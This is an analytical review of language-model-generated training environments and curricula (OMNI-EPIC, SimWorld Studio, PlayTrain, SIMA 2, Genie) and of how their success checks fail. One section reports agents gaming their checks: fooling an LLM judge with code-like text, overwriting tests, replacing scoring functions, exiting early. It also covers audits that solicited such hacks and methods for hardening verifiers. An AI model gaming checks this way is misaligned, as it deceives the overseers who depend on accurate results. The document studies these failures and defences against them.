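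| Full code | New objects, movements, rules and rewards | Writing and repairing a program, then training in a new world | Crashes; objects that don't fit together; a reward or ending that departs from the description |

An error in code can be harder to notice than an error in a sentence, which usually wastes a few attempts and then appears in the log as a failure. The program may run without crashing and still train the robot to do something other than the task described.

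### One bridge, from the archive to a trained robot

The learner in OMNI-EPIC's main experiments is a simulated R2D2 robot with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, and jump. It receives a small camera image and the positions and speeds of its joints. A run starts from three human-written task descriptions, for crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal.

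In one run, the robot had learned to cross the bridge with gaps and another bridge whose segments moved up and down. The system then took the following steps to produce a task that combined the two.

1. Retrieve. The system picks a task at random from the archive and looks up the most similar ones, five learned and five failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of the descriptions and code.
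2. Describe. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, receives these examples and writes a description of the next task, which should be both learnable and interesting. Here it proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments.
3. Write the code. The same model turns the description into a program for PyBullet, a physics simulator, with five worked examples to imitate.
4. Repair. If the program produces an error, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code, up to five times. If the code still fails, the system discards it and proposes a different task.
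5. Filter. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting.
6. Train. The robot practises for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The learning algorithm is DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment and practises partly on those predictions.
7. File or revise. A learned task goes into the archive. A failed one goes back to a language model, which may simplify the world or change the reward. The published settings allow one such revision, after which the task enters the archive as failed.

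The finished bridge has six segments, each 3 m long and 2 m wide. At time t, in seconds, the height of segment i (counting from 0) is

zᵢ(t) = sin(π(t + i/3)) metres

Each segment therefore rises and falls by a metre every two seconds, a sixth of a cycle ahead of the one before. The reward has two components. The robot gets +1 at each step if its body is above the level of the platforms' surface and −1 if not. It also gets

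(d_before − d_after) / Δt

where d is its horizontal distance from the centre of the far platform and Δt is the length of a step. This is simply the speed at which the robot is approaching the platform.

The system starts training from a copy of the policy for the successfully learned task with the closest embedding, in this case the bridge with moving segments. The robot then learned the combined version. To measure how much this helped, Faldor and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch on every task that their five runs had generated. These policies learned a smaller share of the tasks, and the gap widened as the runs went on, so the later tasks built on earlier ones.

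The filter is there because the proposer is given only a few tasks at a time and could repeat one of the others. The filter is lenient, since its prompt counts a task as interesting if it meets any one of several criteria, including being new, useful, creative or fun to watch. In the run that contained the bridge, the filter rejected only one task.

### Mistakes that do not stop the program

The code for the bridge ran and the robot learned to cross, but the program differs from its description in several places. In the description, the task is done when the robot reaches the far platform, which is 3 m across, but the code requires the robot to come within 0.25 m of the platform's centre. That distance is half the platform's thickness, probably used by mistake instead of half its length.

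The parts also don't fit, because six segments and five 1 m gaps take up 23 m and the platforms are only 22 m apart. The last segment therefore overlaps the far platform by 1 m. For the earlier bridge with moving segments, the description specified five 3 m segments to fill 17 m, and the code stretched each one to 3.4 m with no comment about the change.

The rule for ending an episode has a similar flaw. The episode ends when the robot's body drops below the middle of the platforms, but the tops of the segments sink to 0.75 m below that level. If its body sits low enough, the robot counts as having fallen while still standing on the bridge.

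The robot still learned the task despite these mistakes. In another task, a similar mistake could make success impossible or trivially easy without producing an error message.

A second program that Faldor and colleagues print in full, for cleaning up a construction site, matches its description less closely. The robot is supposed to pick up 15 bricks, metal scraps and planks and put each in the right bin while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. In the code, touching an object counts as picking it up. The bins are solid boxes, and an object counts as delivered once it touches the right box. The excavator, which should swing its arm through a half-circle, is a ball moving in a full circle. A robot that mastered this task would have learned only to push objects against three boxes.

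### Two kinds of run

The construction site comes from a run of 200 iterations in which no robot trained. Faldor and colleagues assumed that every task was solved so that they could show more tasks than they had the resources to train on. The tasks spread from the three starting points to include a dodgeball arena, a search and rescue in a two-storey building, and table service in a busy restaurant. Many others were variations on a theme, such as retrieving one object outdoors or several indoors.

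Because every task counted as learned, the proposer received no feedback about what the robot could do. The published prompt says the robot can't grab, carry or stack things and rules out tasks that require it. But at least four of the printed descriptions require the robot to pick something up, including the restaurant task, in which it has to stack the dishes neatly. In a run with training, the robot would presumably have failed most such tasks, and the proposer would have seen those failures. The long run is therefore evidence of how varied the model's proposals are, not of whether a robot could learn them.

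Even the variety of the tasks should be discounted somewhat. Faldor and colleagues point out that the run produced moving platforms, buttons and levers, although the starting tasks contained no moving objects. But the worked examples in the prompts include a boat that sets off when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when it touches a lever.

The second kind of run trained real policies. There were five, all much shorter. In the one described in most detail, which included the rainbow bridge, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1. The failures seem to have influenced later proposals. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks involved no pushing. After it failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles. These changes are what a working closed loop should produce, but examples picked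 from a single run can't establish that the failures caused them. The count of 16 also depends on a success check whose results matched human viewers' judgments 72.7% of the time.

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist policy for each task, so the 16 learned tasks produced 16 policies rather than one policy with 16 skills. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any policy generalises to other tasks. They also trained a four-legged robot with continuous movements on some generated tasks, and it completed several, but the main results all come from the R2D2. Training time is another limit. At an hour per task, training on 200 tasks would take more than eight days on the same machine, even if the robot learned every task at the first attempt.

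### How far "any simulatable task" holds

The claim that OMNI-EPIC could in principle create any simulatable task is based on Python being Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation. In the experiments, though, the model wrote code only for PyBullet, and it was instructed not to change the import statements, which determine what other software a program can use.

Within that limit, code can represent more than the physics engine provides, because the model can add rules. The lava in one of the worked examples is a bumpy orange surface that ends the episode on contact. The bridge segments have no motors, and the program resets their positions at every step. A program could similarly add a thermostat or a board game to a simulator that has neither built in.

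The robot limits the possible tasks more than the programming language does. It has six actions and no gripper, so a task that requires gripping has no solution, however well the code describes it. Even if a Turing-complete language can express a task, the model may be unable to write the program, and a policy may be unable to learn the task in two million steps. Faldor and colleagues accept that their system is not yet "Darwin Complete" in Clune's sense, which they attribute mainly to the choice of simulator. They propose letting the system download and modify existing simulators or write new ones.

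### Richer worlds and faster games

*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) introduces a platform built on Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine with realistic graphics. Its coding agent, SimCoder, assembles streets, villages and container yards from ready-made 3D objects. Automatic checks report objects that overlap or float in the air, and a model that accepts images compares screenshots with the original request. SimCoder then revises the scene. When a fault keeps recurring, SimCoder writes a general fix and stores it for later scenes, much as Voyager stored skills.

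On nine test scenes, a plain coding agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for quality. Purpose-built tools raised the score to 0.45, the checks to 0.55, and the stored fixes to 0.76.

The tasks are much less varied than OMNI-EPIC's. The learner either walks to a given point or finds a given kind of object, and success is judged by its distance from the target. The learners are Qwen3.5 language models that accumulate written lessons from practice while their weights stay frozen. On generated test episodes not used for practice, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate at finding the target object rose from 0% before practice to 14.6% after it, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 22.6% to 31.6%. Spreading the same 200 practice episodes over 30 environments instead of one raised the larger model's success rate by 5.5 percentage points, which supports generating many worlds.

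SimWorld Studio can also make its environments harder as the learner improves. The environments come in eight levels, defined by route length and obstacle density, and SimCoder moves up a level when the learner's success rate passes a threshold. With this curriculum, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 90% on a separate navigation benchmark, compared with 72% after practice at a fixed level and 50% with no practice.

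Some of the 18-point advantage may simply come from harder environments, because the fixed curriculum stayed at level 3 throughout. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* also includes a curriculum that drew levels at random from the whole range, which is the better comparison, but its headline figures omit that curriculum. The feedback can only move the adaptive curriculum between difficulty levels that its designers defined, whereas OMNI-EPIC's proposer can respond to a failure by inventing a different kind of task.

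*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) aims to make games that run fast and are easy to modify. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, takes a short description of a game and writes the whole game as a single JavaScript file. People can play the game in a web browser. For training, a purpose-built program runs the same file without the browser, about 117 times faster.

In PlayTrain, policies trained on 24 generated imitations of well-known research games at an average of 1.07 million steps per second, using one machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, the two million steps that OMNI-EPIC uses for each task would take about two seconds. The two speeds are not directly comparable, because OMNI-EPIC's learning algorithm, DreamerV3, does far more computation per step and the hardware is different. With a slower algorithm and a larger network, PlayTrain ran at 68,000 steps per second,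 and two million steps would still take only about half a minute. If training is this fast, a loop can try many more tasks and discard the bad ones.

A single prompt was typically enough to change a game. In one variant of Breakout, three balls are in play at once and a lost ball doesn't come back. In a variant of Flappy Bird, the bird has to drop through a hoop. People and policies use the same file, so Truong and colleagues could have 20 people play eight of the games for 100 seconds each. At least one of two learning algorithms reached the average human score on six of the eight, taking 1 million steps in one game and 81 million in another.

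PlayTrain is only one component of a curriculum loop, because people decided what to generate and the learners' results did not go back to the model. Its games are two-dimensional and a few hundred lines long, and Truong and colleagues say current models can't reliably write much larger ones. They also note that methods that write code for a fixed simulator, such as OMNI-EPIC, are limited by that simulator's engine. PlayTrain's model writes the game's rules, which loosens that constraint, but only for small 2D worlds.

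### How often generated environments are broken

The published figures measure different kinds of failure and can't be combined into one rate.

| System and model | What was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlayTrain, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The game runs, produces images, and repeats exactly when given the same actions | Every game passed first time |
| SimWorld Studio, Claude Opus 4.6 | Objects don't overlap, in scenes built from text | 0.99 out of 1 |
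| SimWorld Studio, Qwen3.5-27B | The same | 0.99 out of 1 |
| SimWorld Studio, Qwen3.5-9B | The same | 0.37 out of 1 |
| OMNI-EPIC, the run with the bridge | The robot learned the task | 16 of 22 tasks |

PlayTrain's result suggests that strong models writing small games rarely produce code that fails to run. Its check covers very little else, so a game in which the player can't score would pass. Truong and colleagues say that playing a generated game may reveal differences from the intended design. PlayTrain's two games based on commercial titles each needed a handful of corrections.

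The scores for overlapping objects are also easy to misread, because objects are less likely to overlap in a scene that has few of them. Qwen3.5-27B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on overlap, but it scored only 0.17 for the number of objects in those scenes, compared with 0.75 for Opus.

OMNI-EPIC's 200-iteration run leaves out tasks whose code did not run, so it can't show how common they were. In the shorter run, the robot failed 6 of 22 tasks, so at most 6 were impossible if the success check was right about the other 16. A robot can also fail a possible task because the reward was unhelpful or because two million steps were too few. Telling these cases from impossible tasks requires evidence that a solution exists. SimWorld Studio has this evidence for navigation because it picks the start and the goal from areas that the engine's map shows to be connected. There is no equally simple test for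 a task such as kicking a ball past a moving goalkeeper. The most direct evidence would be a successful attempt by a person, which PlayTrain makes easy to obtain, or by a stronger policy.

A builder should therefore record separately whether the code runs, whether it matches the description, whether anyone can solve the task, and whether the learner solved it. If the log contains only the learner's result, a broken environment looks the same as a hard one, and the proposer will choose what to try next on the wrong basis.

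### Safety when a system writes and runs its own code

Faldor and colleagues write that the benefits of general-purpose agents depend on dealing with the risks, including those specific to open-ended systems. They also prompt the model to design tasks that do no harm to people and agree with human values. That instruction applies to the content of a task, so it offers little protection against a program that deletes files or contacts other computers, whether through a mistake or because someone has tampered with the model's input. OMNI-EPIC also has to run the code to find errors before applying its second filter, which checks whether the task is interesting but not whether it is safe.

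For the wider risks, OMNI-EPIC cites *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which was written before language models generated practice environments and covers open-ended search in general. It distinguishes what the designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. Ordinary training tries directly to make the reward match what the designer wants. In open-ended search the link is looser, because the designer sets up conditions in which something good might emerge. The agents' goals can also differ from what the search rewards, as when biological evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction, produced people who use birth control.

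OMNI-EPIC has the same layers. Its designers want capable general agents, the system favours tasks that a model rates as new and learnable, and each policy learns to do whatever the generated code rewards, which at the construction site would be pushing objects against boxes.

Ecoffet and colleagues are unsure how far anyone can control such a process. They contrast the breeding of tame foxes, which took only 30 generations, with the release of cane toads in Australia, which did great ecological damage without solving the problem it was meant to solve. They make few firm recommendations but suggest experiments, such as copying a search partway through, continuing the copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far they diverge. This experiment would be straightforward to run with OMNI-EPIC and would show how predictable its later tasks are.

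Another of their problems, how a search can find good designs without ever testing a catastrophic one, applies directly to generated code. As a simple benchmark, they suggest finding as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a policy that crashes into a wall. Testing code means running it, so checking the results comes too late to prevent damage. The program has to pass inspection first or run somewhere it can do no harm.

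Hughes and colleagues add that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly in its environment. The leading systems they discuss worked in narrow simulations. The researchers regard open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and hope that existing methods for exploring safely and penalising large side effects will work for it too.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are less optimistic about relying on existing methods. They argue that a safety check on an open-ended system expires. Let R(A) be the harm that an observer expects from an output A, given what the observer knows at the time of the check, and let ε be the acceptable limit. The check fails to carry over if an early output A₁ and a later one A₂ satisfy

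R(A₁) ≤ ε and R(A₂) > ε

This is hard to rule out in a system that keeps producing new things, because the outputs already inspected become less and less representative. In OMNI-EPIC, someone who reviewed the first 50 programs would learn little about the 500th.

The argument shows why one inspection is not enough, but it doesn't show that later outputs will be harmful, since an output can be novel without being harmful. The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite also differ considerably from curriculum loops. In one, an email agent began deleting a user's messages after losing an instruction to ask first. They present such cases as early signs in systems that are not fully open-ended. The email case looks more like a memory failure than a result of open-ended search, though it does show that the harm a system can do depends heavily on its permissions.

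For a simulated robot on an isolated computer, the immediate risk is small, and standard precautions such as blocking access to the network and other files and limiting time and memory deal with most of it. SimWorld Studio already gives its agent a tool that runs arbitrary Python inside the game engine, and *SIMWORLD STUDIO* notes that this interface runs on the user's own machine. Isolation becomes harder to maintain if developers follow Faldor and colleagues' plan for reaching any simulatable task, because a system that downloads, installs and modifies simulators needs some of the permissions that isolation withholds.

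## Checking that a task was done

The designers of a fixed game can write a test for every task before training starts. Crafter's 22 achievements, for example, are conditions in the game's code. A proposer that invents tasks needs a new test for each one, and no person is there to write it. Faldor and colleagues call the missing component a universal reward function, which could evaluate, for any task, whether the learner had completed it.

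Generated code can check some tasks. It is fast and gives the same result for the same attempt, but it can use only what the simulator records. A model that accepts images could judge tasks that are hard to express in code, such as tidying a room or arranging boxes to look like an elephant. People can judge most tasks, but they are too slow for a loop that runs thousands of episodes.

In OMNI-EPIC, the result of this check determines whether a task enters the archive as learned or failed, whether a language model rewrites the environment, and which policies are available as starting points for later tasks. Voyager collected 73% fewer items without its check.

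### Why "run forward" needs two functions

Faldor and colleagues use the task "run forward" to explain the difference between a reward and a success check. The check only has to test whether the robot's position along one axis has passed a threshold. This test would be too sparse a reward for an untrained robot to learn from. During training, the robot should be rewarded for forward speed and for rhythmic joint movements that resemble running.

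A reward of this kind helps the robot learn but is a poor measure of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is 10 m away and the reward gives 1 point per metre gained and 0.1 points per step of rhythmic leg movement. A robot that runs to the line in 200 steps gets 30 points and the episode ends, while one that jogs on the spot for 1,000 steps gets 100. Training would therefore favour jogging on the spot, and a system that judged success by total reward would rate the jogging robot higher, even though it would fail the position test.

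Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The position test also has a loophole, since a robot that falls across the line passes without having run. But the robot gets no reward for passing the test, so training does not teach it to exploit the loophole. Faldor and colleagues therefore consider a separate check less vulnerable to reward hacking.

Their argument is sound for training on a single task but weaker for the loop as a whole. OMNI-EPIC reuses the policies that pass and rewrites the tasks that fail. Over many tasks, this selects for worlds and policies that pass the check, including those that pass by mistake. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, because each task is checked once or twice, compared with two million rewarded steps.

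Two functions can also share a mistake, especially if the same model writes both. In OMNI-EPIC's construction-site task, the success check is a separate function, but it reads a list that the reward function fills in, so any error in that list carries over to the check's result. The reward function marks a brick as delivered once the robot has touched the brick and the brick has touched the right box, and the mark stays even if something later knocks the brick away. The check only confirms that every object has a mark and that the robot is within a metre of its starting point.

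### Code, video and 50 human judges

Faldor and colleagues first tried using a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to judge whether the robot had completed its task. They gave it the task description, the environment code and a snapshot of the robot for every second of the attempt. They told it to answer "failed" when unsure, and to fail any task that the environment made impossible. Such models were not accurate enough in these preliminary tests from 2024, so the researchers had the language model that wrote each environment also write a success check.

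In a user study with 50 participants, people's judgements matched the code's verdicts 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the code was more often too lenient or too strict. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts people judged successful, because if that was 72.7% of them, a check that passed every attempt would have matched just as often. Some of the disagreements may be the viewers' mistakes, since someone watching the robot cross a bridge can't easily tell whether it came within 0.25 m of a platform's centre, as the code required.

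By using code, the researchers also lost a way to catch worlds that did not match the task description. The vision-language model had that description and could have noticed a mismatch, but a check written along with the world is likely to repeat any misreading of the task. Faldor and colleagues expected vision-language models to improve enough to replace code, and SIMA 2, described below, relied on one a year later.

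### How wrong verdicts spread through an archive

If a robot trains on 100 tasks and learns 60 of them, a check that wrongly fails 25% of the learned tasks and wrongly passes 30% of the others will agree with the truth on 73% of the tasks. These error rates are invented, but the resulting agreement is close to OMNI-EPIC's figure.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has learned the task (60) | 45 | 15 |
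| Robot has not learned the task (40) | 12 | 28 |

The archive now lists 57 tasks as learned, but the robot can't do 12 of them (21%). It lists 43 as failed, but the robot can do 15 of those (35%).

OMNI-EPIC's proposer receives five learned and five failed tasks at a time. If these were drawn at random from the archive, 71% of prompts would include at least one "learned" task that the robot can't do, and 90% would include at least one "failed" task that it can. A proposer that combined two skills from the learned list, as with the rainbow bridge, would have a 38% chance of relying on at least one skill the robot lacks. The robot would probably fail the combined task, and the proposer might infer that combining skills is too hard. OMNI-EPIC actually retrieves similar tasks, so the errors in one prompt may well have a common cause.

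False verdicts also distort measures of difficulty. If the same assumed error rates apply to single attempts, a task with a true success rate p has a measured rate of

q = 0.75p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.45p

| Task | True success rate | Measured rate | True p(1 − p) | Measured p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Half learned | 50% | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.19 |

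A curriculum that keeps tasks with measured success rates between 10% and 90% would keep the impossible, half-learned and mastered tasks. The learnability score would still rank the half-learned task first, but the other two would get nearly as much practice. A more accurate judge, with the 9% error rates that ChatGPT had in LMA3's text-based kitchen, would measure a success rate of 9% on the impossible task and 91% on the mastered one, so the curriculum would exclude both.

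Constant errors distort learning progress less, because they cancel when the curriculum subtracts an earlier success rate from a later one. An impossible task still shows no progress. A real improvement from 10% to 20% is measured as a rise of 4.5 percentage points, which is harder to detect but still positive.

This protection fails if the learner discovers how to trigger a false pass. Suppose its measured pass rate on the impossible task climbs from 30% to 60% because it found a flaw in the check. The apparent progress of 30 points is more than six times the 4.5 points from the real improvement. A learning-progress curriculum would then give the learner more practice at exploiting the flaw.

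The formula assumes that errors occur at random across attempts. But generated code is often wrong in the same way every time, so an impossible task may have a measured success rate of 100%, and running more attempts will not reveal the error.

### Learners that satisfy the check instead of the task

The best-documented recent cases of faulty checks involve language-model agents doing office and programming tasks, where developers often use the check itself as the training reward. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such agents, describes reinforcement learning experiments in which part of the reward came from a language-model judge. In some search tasks, the agent needed only one write action to succeed, such as sending a message with the answer. It learned to fill that action with text that looked like increasingly complicated code, which the task didn't call for, and the judge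 began passing wrong answers. Training reinforced this behavior because it earned reward.

Some agents interfere with the test directly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists earlier reports of models that overwrote the tests for their code, deleted the conditions a test was meant to check, replaced the scoring function, or ended the program early to get a passing score. The paper itself is about a subtler failure in reasoning tasks, where the model leaves the checker intact but passes it without doing the intended reasoning. The tasks ask for a general rule that covers a set of positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A list of the positive examples would meet both conditions without containing a general rule, so a checker that tests only those conditions would accept the list.

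Two audits from 2026 measured how common such weaknesses are. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models were told to look for hacks but could not read the checking code. They found at least one way to pass without doing the task for 409 of the tasks (22%). Ordinary agents would not cheat at this rate, because these models were told to cheat. The rate may be closer to what a long training run would find, since reinforcement learning also tries many variations and reinforces those that earn reward.

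*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined training data for the task of fixing reported software faults. Of 873 attempts, 19.4% passed their tests with a fix that behaved differently from the reference fix in a situation the fault report described. Some of these may be honest mistakes that the tests missed, but either way, a model rewarded for incomplete fixes learns to produce them. The audit also cites evidence that reward hacking learned in coding environments can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

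These audits cast some doubt on the claim, in a survey by Li and colleagues, that the evaluation of an environment's correctness is well established, unlike that of its diversity, complexity and fidelity. Evaluation frameworks exist, but models could still pass about a fifth of the tasks in the first audit by cheating, and about a fifth of the attempts in the second passed with a fix that differed from the reference.

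Generated physical worlds can have the same kind of flaw, as the construction-site task shows. No robot trained on that task, so it is unknown whether one would have found the shortcut.

### Testing the check before trusting it

The most direct way to catch a faulty check is to run it on a solution known to be right. *Gaia2* includes such solutions and also alters them in ways that should or should not change the verdict. An altered solution might reword a message, which should still pass, or send it to the wrong person, which should fail. Running the check on both kinds of altered solution shows whether it fails correct solutions or passes incorrect ones.

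A repaired check needs a trial run as much as the original does. In the software audit, a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, and 61.9% of them rejected the reference fix. Without a trial run, most of the repairs would have replaced a false pass with a false failure. The audit therefore runs each new test on the reference fix, has a language model assess the test, and then runs it on the faulty fix it is supposed to catch.

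A second, independent check can block a particular hack. *Gaia2* added a check of writing style that did not depend on the task, and in follow-up experiments this stopped the agent from fooling the judge with code-like text. The check worked because its designers had already seen the hack. A learner might find another hack that passes the style check.

An adversarial test searches for hacks before the learner finds them. The command-line audit collected 3,632 successful hacks on its 409 weak tasks, or about nine per task, so fixing one often leaves others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* therefore repeats the search and repair many times. It keeps the same, weaker model as the attacker and spends more computation on each check, to test whether this also protects against stronger models. Such protection matters in a curriculum loop because, if the loop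 works as intended, the learner keeps improving while the checks already in the archive stay the same. Each repair must also still let legitimate solutions pass.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known flaws in an environment so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This measures an agent's tendency to cheat without relying on a judge's opinion. But someone has to adapt the planted flaw to each environment, and the method assumes that the environment has no other serious bugs, which is a poor assumption for freshly generated code. Intent is also hard to establish, because an agent might open a forbidden file out of curiosity, and a weak agent might trigger the flaw by accident.

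Most of these remedies need a correct solution, which a newly invented robot task seldom has. Builders can still catch cruder false passes by testing a robot that does nothing and one that acts at random. Both should fail nearly every task. If either passes, the check is broken or the task is trivial, and the system can reject the task before training on it. For the most important tasks, a stronger policy or a human player can supply a correct solution.

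### SIMA 2: a model that sets the tasks and scores them

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) relied more on a model's judgement than OMNI-EPIC did. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial 3D games as a person would, watching video of the screen and using key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data. Julian Togelius, a professor quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

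The learner is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model. SIMA Team trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that had hand-made checks. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

Commercial games rarely expose their internal data, so most of the hand-made checks looked for on-screen text, particular pixel colours or key presses. SIMA Team tightened these checks after the first version of the agent. For some tasks, the text had to stay on screen for several seconds, and for others the agent could take only a limited number of actions after finishing. Both changes make it harder to pass by accident, for instance by flicking through menus until the right word appears. Where no such check was possible, five people rated each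 video.

A person has to write each of these checks, so they don't suit a proposer that invents tasks. For learning in a new game, SIMA Team used a loop with two other Gemini models:

1. The proposer, which SIMA Team calls the task setter, receives the current situation in the game and gives an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. The judge watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, using a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
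4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The proposer can use the scores to choose tasks that practise weaker skills.

To set the rubric, the researchers adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos in a small dataset. This is a reasonable way to tune a judge to pick the better of two attempts, but it is weaker evidence that a score of 50 correctly separates finished tasks from unfinished ones. SIMA Team gives no agreement rate to compare with OMNI-EPIC's 72.7%.

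The design also does not keep the reward separate from the success check. It uses one score to train the learner, to show the proposer which skills are weak, and, in most of the tests, to measure the final result.

| Test | Who chose the practice tasks | Who judged the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | People | Gemini judge | Passed under a quarter before, all of them after |
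| ASKA, progress through the game | Gemini | People gave instructions, and the game showed what the agent built | Built a shelter within an hour |
| Genie 3, urban worlds used in training | A set list of tasks | Gemini judge | Scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
| Genie 3, natural worlds kept out of training | No practice | Gemini judge | Scores rose on most tasks |

### A Viking village

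SIMA 2 had never trained on ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. The game has been on sale only since June 2024, in an unfinished version, so Gemini's training data probably included much less about it than GPT-4's did about Minecraft. People new to the game succeeded on about 32% of their first attempts at 25 of the ASKA tasks that SIMA Team used to test its agents.

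In the first experiment, people wrote a fixed list of practice tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. The fixed list let SIMA Team compare scores between rounds of training. The original agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

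The same judge produced these scores and the training signal. If it gave too high a score to some habit, such as standing directly in front of the campfire, training would strengthen the habit and raise the score whether or not the fire went out. The comparison with people has the same problem, because only the agent had trained to satisfy this rubric. The rubric takes off points for unnecessary actions, so a person who completed every task but looked around on the way could score lower than the agent.

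The improvement may still be real. SIMA Team shows the trained agent putting out a campfire and finding a rain collector, neither of which it could do before. And if nothing had improved, the judge would have had to be very lenient to report a rise from a quarter of the tasks to all of them. But the size of the gain is uncertain, and SIMA Team could have measured it better by testing the agent before and after training with the screen-based checks it had already written for ASKA.

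In the second experiment, the Gemini proposer chose the practice tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games. The proposer assigned more practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

SIMA Team then tested the agent in a way that depended much less on the judge. A person gave the agent step-by-step instructions, trying to get as far as possible through the game's technology tree in one hour. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter. The game doesn't let an agent build a shelter without the right materials, however good the attempt looks on video, so the shelter is better evidence of new skills than the perfect result on the fixed list.

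The test showed that the agent could carry out instructions, but not that it could plan a route to a shelter, because the person decided what to do next. The agent improved by practising in ASKA with Gemini's scores, but SIMA Team did not compare it with an agent that had practised for equally long on randomly chosen tasks. How much of the gain came from Gemini's choice of tasks is therefore unknown.

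### Practice in worlds made of video

SIMA Team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world as video from a text description or a starting image. After each key press, the model generates what the player would see next. Genie 3 is a second way to reach the very large space of environments that OMNI-EPIC tried to reach with code. SIMA Team presents the experiment as the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model of the kind Clune proposed.

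A program such as OMNI-EPIC's bridge stores the position of every object, so another program can check whether the task was done. A Genie 3 world has no such list of objects. "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal," Google said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, so something else has to judge success from the video.

The agent practised in urban scenes, mostly on finding its way to objects, such as a lollipop in a candy store. SIMA Team then tested it in natural scenes, for example on walking to a red mushroom. Higher scores there are harder to explain as memorised tricks, because both the places and the tasks were new to the agent. But the same judge scored both sets of tasks, and a habit that raised the agent's scores in urban scenes might also raise them in natural ones. The trained agent did no better than the original on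 a minority of the natural tasks.

Testing the agent outside the generated world would remove much of this doubt. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes such a test. Their agent, Dreamer 4, practised inside a learned model of Minecraft and became the first to obtain diamonds in the game using only recorded data for training. It obtained them in Minecraft itself, so errors in the learned model could not inflate the result. Hafner and colleagues also write that earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments. That may be one reason the Genie 3 tasks involved mostly walking and little building or crafting.

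Google DeepMind has since released a successor. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced more advanced physics, more natural human movement, sound, and simulations that Gemini models can control. Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Success can still be hard to judge in more realistic worlds. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift over time, and gives the example of a castle that has gained a tower by the time the player comes back. Drift can make a good attempt fail if a red mushroom disappears while the agent is walking around a rock, or let a bad attempt pass if a new one appears in front of a lost agent. Such errors are likely to be more common in long tasks, which give the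 world more time to change.

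## Generating practice levels for one hard game: Dreaming in Code and a rule-based rival

OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2 had open-ended aims, so it was hard to say how much their learners should have achieved. A proposer can have the narrower job of writing practice levels to help one learner master one fixed game. It is then easier to test whether the levels help, because the game already contains success checks that people wrote. Researchers can also train the same learner without the proposer for the same number of steps and compare the two scores in the unmodified game.

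### Two forerunners from 2024

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to design practice levels for Crafter. GPT-4 chose values for a fixed set of settings, such as the terrain, the starting inventory and how common each resource was, rather than writing code. The learner trained for 120,000 steps on four such levels and for another 120,000 in the ordinary game. A test then measured the learner's success rate on each achievement, and GPT-4 received these rates before designing the next set of levels. After four cycles, the learner trained for a million more steps in ordinary Crafter.

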